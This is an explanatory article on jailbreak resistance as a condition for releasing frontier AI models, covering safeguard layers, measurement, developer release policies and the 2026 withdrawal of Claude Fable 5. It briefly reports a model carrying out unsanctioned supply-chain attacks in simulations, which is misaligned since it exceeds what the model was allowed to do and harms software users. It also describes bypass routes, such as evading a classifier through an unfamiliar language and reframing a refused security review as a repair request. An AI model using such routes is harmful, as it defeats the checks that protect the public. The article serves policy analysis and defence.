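# Jailbreak resistance as a condition for releasing frontier AI models

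## What a jailbreak is and how resistance to it is tested

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent, such as writing malicious software or helping with a biological weapon. Jailbreaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because their unrestricted answers could do the most harm. Developers, governments and outside testers disagree about whether a known jailbreak should keep such a model off the market. The disagreement became public in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 under a US government order over a reported jailbreak, then restored it less than three weeks later.

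Jailbreaks exist partly because developers train a language model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Refusal training may not cover every way of framing a request, as Kumari points out in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026. A model's answers also vary, so a prompt that fails once may work when someone alters or repeats it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes complete robustness as "probably impossible" for any model. Testers therefore measure jailbreak resistance, meaning how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

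### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. Developers stack them so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its own report on three models it released in July 2026, describes such a stack in some detail, and Anthropic's stack is broadly similar.

The first safeguard is control over which accounts get help. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity help for users it has vetted. Its later model GPT-6 Astra can also refuse more broadly when the company has flagged a user as a possible high risk, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Clever wording doesn't get around these account restrictions, so an attacker needs an account that looks ordinary or one that belongs to a vetted user.

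The request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches a sensitive field. If it does, a slower model decides what kind of threat the content poses, if any, and whether to block it. A jailbreak has to look harmless to the classifier but still make sense to the main model, which is easier when the classifier is the weaker of the two. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, gives the example of a conversation in a language that the main model understands and the classifier does not.

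The next layer is the main model's own training to refuse forbidden requests. To get past it, an attacker has to make the model treat a forbidden request as an acceptable one. OpenAI tests this layer without the classifiers. It reports that on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the July models.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume or stop it. A jailbreak must therefore produce an answer that helps the attacker but that the system does not identify as harmful.

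In the last layer, after the exchange, automated systems check an account's conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and OpenAI may then restrict or ban the account. An attacker therefore has to avoid detection for as long as the project lasts.

A stack of safeguards protects better when its layers miss different attacks. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, independently of one another, one attack in a thousand would get through. But a disguise that gets an attack past one AI system can also get it past another, so the real rate may be much higher. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

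### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour in a domain without the attacker having to redesign it for each request. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. For cybersecurity, it reasons that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a task needs 50 steps and the attacker has to break the safeguards again at each one, with a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of getting through all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak makes success much more likely because the same technique keeps working from step to step.

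The argument is weaker when a single answer is enough to cause harm. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, one of two such proposals, Anthropic acknowledges that a narrow technique could still expose an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software.

People also use "jailbreak" loosely for events of other kinds. One is the leak of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts. Prompt injection is a more serious matter. In the usual case someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads while working for a user, and the user is the victim. (OpenAI stretches the term to include users who try to override a developer's instructions, which blurs the line with jailbreaks.)

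A model may also misbehave without being tricked. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that others later install. Jailbreak resistance offers little protection against such behaviour because no user is trying to bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra accordingly covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour under separate points.

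### Three ways to measure resistance

The simplest measure of jailbreak resistance is the share of attempts that succeed. Kumari cites a test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts in which Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built one fixed test set for Astra from prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those earlier models were therefore bound to do badly. To test whether Astra's resistance extended to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

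A model that blocks every attempt using one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to others. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best one it found barely reduced Sol's performance on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards running, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time, which fell to 0% after OpenAI added defences. UK AISI found other universal jailbreaks for the same model.

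A second measure is the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It comes from red-teaming, in which people with permission try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, an expert can change the attack in response to the safeguards. But the result depends on who the expert is and how much the developer has revealed about the safeguards. It also covers only the time needed to find the jailbreak, and once someone publishes the technique, the next user may need only minutes. Automation makes the hours harder to interpret. In February 2026 UK AISI announced a method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which replaces some of the expert's time with computing time.

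The third measure is how much money a reliable jailbreak costs, including failed attempts, computing, wages and replacement accounts. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average to get the first success. At $2 a try and a 1% chance of success, that is $200. This measure comes closest to what an attacker would consider, but figures are hard to find. Anthropic calls successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 "very costly and high-effort to produce" but gives no amount. A figure also means little unless the type of attacker is specified, since an amount that stops an amateur is trivial for a state.

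### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. Cutting the chance per try to 0.1% only raises the number of tries needed for a 95% chance to about 3,000. OpenAI also accounts for repeated attempts when it tests Astra against attackers who adjust their approach. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

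Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can give a probability that is too low or too high. Attackers learn from refusals, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Repeating the same prompt may work much less often than the formula suggests. If the average success rate is 1% because one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen prompt 300 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Bans also cut a series of attempts short, and a developer who notices the attempts may fix the weakness.

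### Missed attacks and false positives

A developer could stop nearly every jailbreak by blocking nearly every request, but this would cause many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A stricter classifier misses fewer attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

Anthropic explains its choice in terms of a safety margin, meaning requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. An attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material in this margin and gains little of use, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It says it blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see even more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers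 to new threats.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of a million requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests.

OpenAI's figures show both missed harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. On a deliberately difficult test set, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol itself avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe answers to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Better training can improve both rates at once, as OpenAI claims it did with Astra. But a developer that reports fewer successful attacks should also report how many harmless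 requests its system now blocks.

### How long UK AISI's experts needed

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the effort required had increased. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new technique to jailbreak another released six months later. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, and UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

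This roughly fortyfold difference comes from two models in one of the most heavily defended domains, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. A model's safeguards were often much easier to break outside biology, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, took very little time to break.

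In July 2026, OpenAI published more recent results from UK AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations worked in rounds, as they had on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. In each round, UK AISI attacked the safeguards and OpenAI then strengthened them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some supported long tasks such as developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

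These hours are not evidence that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result, because the domain was different. An outsider would probably need longer, since UK AISI had help that ordinary attackers don't get, including the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, but OpenAI still released the model, arguing that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. A rule that barred release whenever experts could still find a universal jailbreak would have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol and every system in UK AISI's 2025 findings.

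### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

To estimate how much harm would follow a jailbreak, testers measure the model's abilities, ideally with its safeguards disabled, because the time a jailbreak takes does not show this. According to OpenAI, UK AISI ran attacks on simulated computer networks with the cyber classifiers disabled to measure what the underlying model could do. In ability tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks when given initial access and told to proceed.

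A release decision needs evidence of both what a model can do and how well it resists jailbreaks. A model that anyone can jailbreak in ten minutes adds little danger if its answers go no further than existing tools, but the safety of a very capable model may depend almost entirely on its safeguards. Officials cannot infer one result from the other. UK AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, using data from a public attack competition, and found that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into building and testing them.

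## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the 2025 releases that depended on safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users, in July. Neither company could rule out that its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under their own voluntary policies, they could release such a model only with extra safeguards that they judged strong enough, so jailbreak resistance became part of the test for release.

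### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also applied when Anthropic had not yet established that a model fell well short of that ability, as with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

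The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to make its safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability, and it set seven criteria. The red-teaming criterion, which bears most directly on jailbreaks, required Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. A jailbreak that worked only occasionally, or that revealed only what a search engine would, did not breach this criterion. Another criterion required Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they gave attackers no meaningful help. The other five covered mapping the threats, layering the defences, monitoring, access for vetted users, and models running on other companies' platforms.

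Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which extract "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" for most questions in a domain. After consulting biosecurity experts, it concluded that making biological weapons is slow, takes skill and often fails, so a person relying on AI would have to keep asking questions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

Anthropic cited red-teaming of its new classifiers and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, as evidence that the safeguards would hold. It also described a way to repair the classifiers within days to weeks. When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model writes many similar ones, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. The bounty and other tests revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found remedies.

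This evidence had two gaps. The pre-launch bounty tested the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. A more capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker one would misread, so the results may not fully apply to Opus 4. The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

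The technique behind these classifiers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier for requests and another for answers.

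The answer classifier works while the main model is still writing. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

This is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (y = 1), given the k tokens written so far. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail to that model's.

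One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count it against the classifiers. A release decision concerns the whole system, however, and a real attacker would have gained as much from this error as from a flaw in the classifier.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained improved classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. In the automated test mentioned earlier, these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the thousands of hours of human attacks tested only the prototype, so the experiments did not show that one system could withstand such attacks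 while adding so few refusals and so little computing.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient successor. The new system combines classifiers that assess a request and its answer together, a two-stage check, and probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's activations. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 later used similar ideas. A wider range of attackers also tested versions of the successor: UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the research organisation FAR.AI, and red-teamers recruited through the bounty platform HackerOne.

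### ChatGPT agent and "High" capability

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In biology and chemistry, a model has "High" capability if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the model as High, the first time it had treated any model that way in this domain.

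The decision required OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before release. Under the April 2025 edition of the framework, the company can show this by arguing that malicious users could not get the help they wanted because the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people had access. Since OpenAI was selling ChatGPT agent to ordinary subscribers, it had to rely on jailbreak resistance and monitoring. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) with the launch. The safeguards included several of the layers that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6.

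UK AISI had far more access than the public has when it looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off individual safeguards during testing so that UK AISI could attack the others separately.

VentureBeat (2025) reported that 16 security researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to attack ChatGPT agent and found seven universal exploits, although another account credits these to UK AISI. OpenAI still released the system, so it must have judged whether the risk remaining after testing and repairs was low enough, rather than ruling out any model in which testers had found a universal jailbreak. The following month, it also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, as High in biology and chemistry.

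### The argument for a release gate

In 2026, the US government used against Claude Fable 5 a version of the argument that a model's release should depend on its jailbreak resistance.

1. The model can give people substantial help in causing a catastrophe, beyond what they could get elsewhere.
2. Only the safeguards keep the public from using this ability.
3. People who would misuse the ability can break the safeguards.
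4. Releasing the model therefore gives those people the dangerous ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had the dangerous ability, though neither had established that its model did. This was reasonable, since tests of dangerous abilities take longest to interpret when a model is close to the threshold, and a developer that waited for proof might release a dangerous model before getting it. But uncertainty weakens the argument for requiring safeguards. If there is a one-in-five chance that a model has the ability, the expected harm from a jailbreak is a fifth of what it would be if the ability were certain. It falls further if an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model.

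Safeguards are also only one of the obstacles to building a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail at any of several difficult steps. Anthropic cites these difficulties as part of its reason for worrying less about single answers. But a model's help is dangerous because it may substitute for some of the missing expertise. The more of the process a model can guide, the closer safeguards come to being the only obstacle.

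Attackers could also get around the safeguards by stealing the model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. Jailbreak resistance was therefore the more important protection against the kind of attacker Anthropic's policy addressed.

Attackers can break the safeguards of nearly every model if "break" means getting some forbidden material. Sharma and colleagues require more before they count a jailbreak as serious help to non-experts. The answers must be reliably correct, because a novice can't check them, and they must cover the vast majority of the questions that come up in enough detail to act on. A person with six good answers out of ten would have something useful but might be unable to finish. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable, so the attacker gets worse answers.

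So the extent to which the conclusion holds depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Releasing a model with safeguards that an amateur can defeat in ten minutes is close to releasing it with none. If a specialist needs weeks to defeat them and the developer fixes the weakness soon afterwards, far fewer people gain the ability, and they have it for less time.

### If every safeguard breaks eventually

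UK AISI has broken every system it tested. The obvious objection is that requiring unbreakable safeguards would therefore stop every release, while accepting breakable ones may make the requirement seem pointless.

Defenders of requiring jailbreak resistance before release can reply that an imperfect safeguard can still reduce harm. Making jailbreaks more difficult rules out attackers who lack the money, skill or patience, and detection can stop others before they finish. Suppose a weapons project requires 50 exchanges with a model, and monitoring has an independent 2% chance of exposing the attacker at each one. The attacker has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of completing all 50 unnoticed. If the chance of exposure is only 0.1% per exchange, that rises to about 95%. Even good detection achieves little if the only consequence is a ban and the attacker can open another account.

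This reply shows that safeguards help, but a release decision also needs a limit on the remaining risk. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse a model, and each one who got past its safeguards would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%. If the safeguards stopped 99% of these people, it would fall to about 0.1%. Someone would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and red-teaming can't settle that.

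The limit also has to account for time. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer must notice and fix it before attackers complete a harmful project. Anthropic's criteria on red-teaming and rapid repair belong together because a developer that is slow to fix jailbreaks needs safeguards that are harder to break.

### Developers set the pass mark and grade themselves

The ASL-3 standard defined its limit with words such as "highly unlikely", "consistently" and "greatly" rather than numbers. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the standard did not specify how many hours red-teamers should spend, what access they should have or what result would count as a failure. It reasoned that the right pass mark depends on factors such as how well it monitors use and how quickly it can respond. This is a fair point about the engineering, but the lack of a fixed pass mark allowed the company to decide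 what counted as a pass after seeing the results. For Opus 4, it wrote that "we believe" the measures met the standard.

A developer can also change the standard it has to meet. On 14 May 2025, the month it launched Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security requirement by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its measures had to withstand. The change concerned theft of the model rather than jailbreaks, and Anthropic published its reasoning.

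OpenAI's release drew similar criticism. A model with High capability also needs strong protection against theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical analysis of the system card published in July 2025, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to meet this requirement, and added that such a claim would in any case be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Semafor quoted the publication Transformer as saying that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to apply safeguards.

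Outside testing partly answers these critics, because bounty hunters earn money by proving a developer wrong and a government institute has no product to sell. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's precaution, detailed disclosure and extensive external red-teaming. Outside testers can make weaknesses harder to ignore, but under these policies they cannot stop a release. The developer chooses how much access they get and decides whether their findings matter.

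Anthropic's self-assessment extends to how well it finds jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of developing an internal method that matched or exceeded everything the participants in its bug bounties could find, and it planned to judge success in its own report. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company announced that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison of an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. If the result is sound, Anthropic can find more jailbreaks before attackers do. The company would also depend less on outsiders to find them, which is a reason to have the comparison checked independently.

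### What Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the protections were not ready.

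Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

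Anthropic addresses jailbreak resistance in both its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming and bounties. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong case that users cannot reliably and sustainably jailbreak the safeguards. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, even well-funded teams should be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's own minimum is tied to an earlier defence, so it would not automatically rise as models became more dangerous. Neither the plans nor the recommendations include a separate threshold for cyberattacks.

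The remaining commitments to delay are narrow. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay as necessary in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to accelerate AI progress dramatically.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | When the duty to delay ends |
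|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has made the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | When it has done so |

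A universal jailbreak for biological weapons alone would not trigger either duty. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision with the company. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

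The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with implementing the ASL-3 safeguards but argues that it has basically given up on hard barriers to release. In a second post, he calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. This lets outsiders examine more of the company's reasoning but leaves them fewer fixed promises to hold it to.

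### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework still bars the company from deploying any High-capability model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

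The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. When a model reaches such a level for misuse, the company develops safeguards, tests how well they withstand attack and writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Jailbreak tests are part of the evidence, but the framework sets no required number of hours or success rate. At all three companies, then, insiders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

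In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions), though no binding rule required it. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), describes only this delay in training. A CNN story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He also called for blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, a stricter condition than Anthropic's own policy contains.

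## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn and restored over a jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI made the 2025 release decisions themselves, but in June 2026 the US government overrode one of Anthropic's. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, officials acted on a report that researchers had jailbroken it, and the company took the model offline for everyone.

### Two versions of one model

The ability that worried officials dates from April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations an earlier model called Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities in software and combine them into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it let vetted companies use Mythos to repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws.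 Glasswing started with 12 partners and added about 40 US software companies. The administration then approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products that run on the same new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners doing defensive work. Those partners included Apple, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) noted on launch day.

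Fable 5 subscribers therefore had access to a model with the hacking skills of Mythos 5, and only the safeguards kept them from using those skills. The argument for a release gate is stronger for Fable 5 than for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because Anthropic had said outright that the ability existed and was dangerous. A cyberattack also doesn't require the materials and laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon.

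Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own teams spent thousands of hours red-teaming them without finding a universal jailbreak. The company began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

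### From a phone call to a shutdown

In launch week, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards normally blocked. Amazon promptly reported the finding to Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call that White House officials had scheduled for another reason. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

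The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. Anthropic's executives replied that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

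Anthropic says that at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls. Anthropic had switched them off by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter told Anthropic that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduced the wording from Bloomberg. The letter did not tell the company to shut anything down. The license requirement covered every country and every "foreign person", wherever that person was.

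Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it abroad, and is called a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to a French engineer in California as much as to a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Because the order also took effect immediately, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

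The government may have meant the controls to force a full takedown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable 3* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report as official confirmation that it did. He also argues that the government had no reason to include Mythos 5, since vetted partners were using it to repair software and the reported problem lay in Fable 5's safeguards. The first reports did not clearly separate the two models. An official told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) on the order, that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

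The order also shut out UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Lawyers questioned whether export law applied. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it was unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

### What the Amazon researchers showed

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). Her review, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the most detailed description of the experiment by an outsider.

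The researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model on open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

As Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*, the technique could help an attacker because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But it did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos alarming, which was to find several flaws and chain them into an attack by itself.

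Anthropic's description of the finding changed slightly. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris does not mention an exploit. Anthropic and Moussouris may be describing the same code, since a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw.

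Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It reports that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. These models included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The eight were Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4) and five of Anthropic's own, among them Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

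If this is right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and it did not report in its announcement how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got. The flaws were also easy to find, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the catalogued ones. Testing models on flaws that all of them can find does not show whether Fable 5 would find more than the others.

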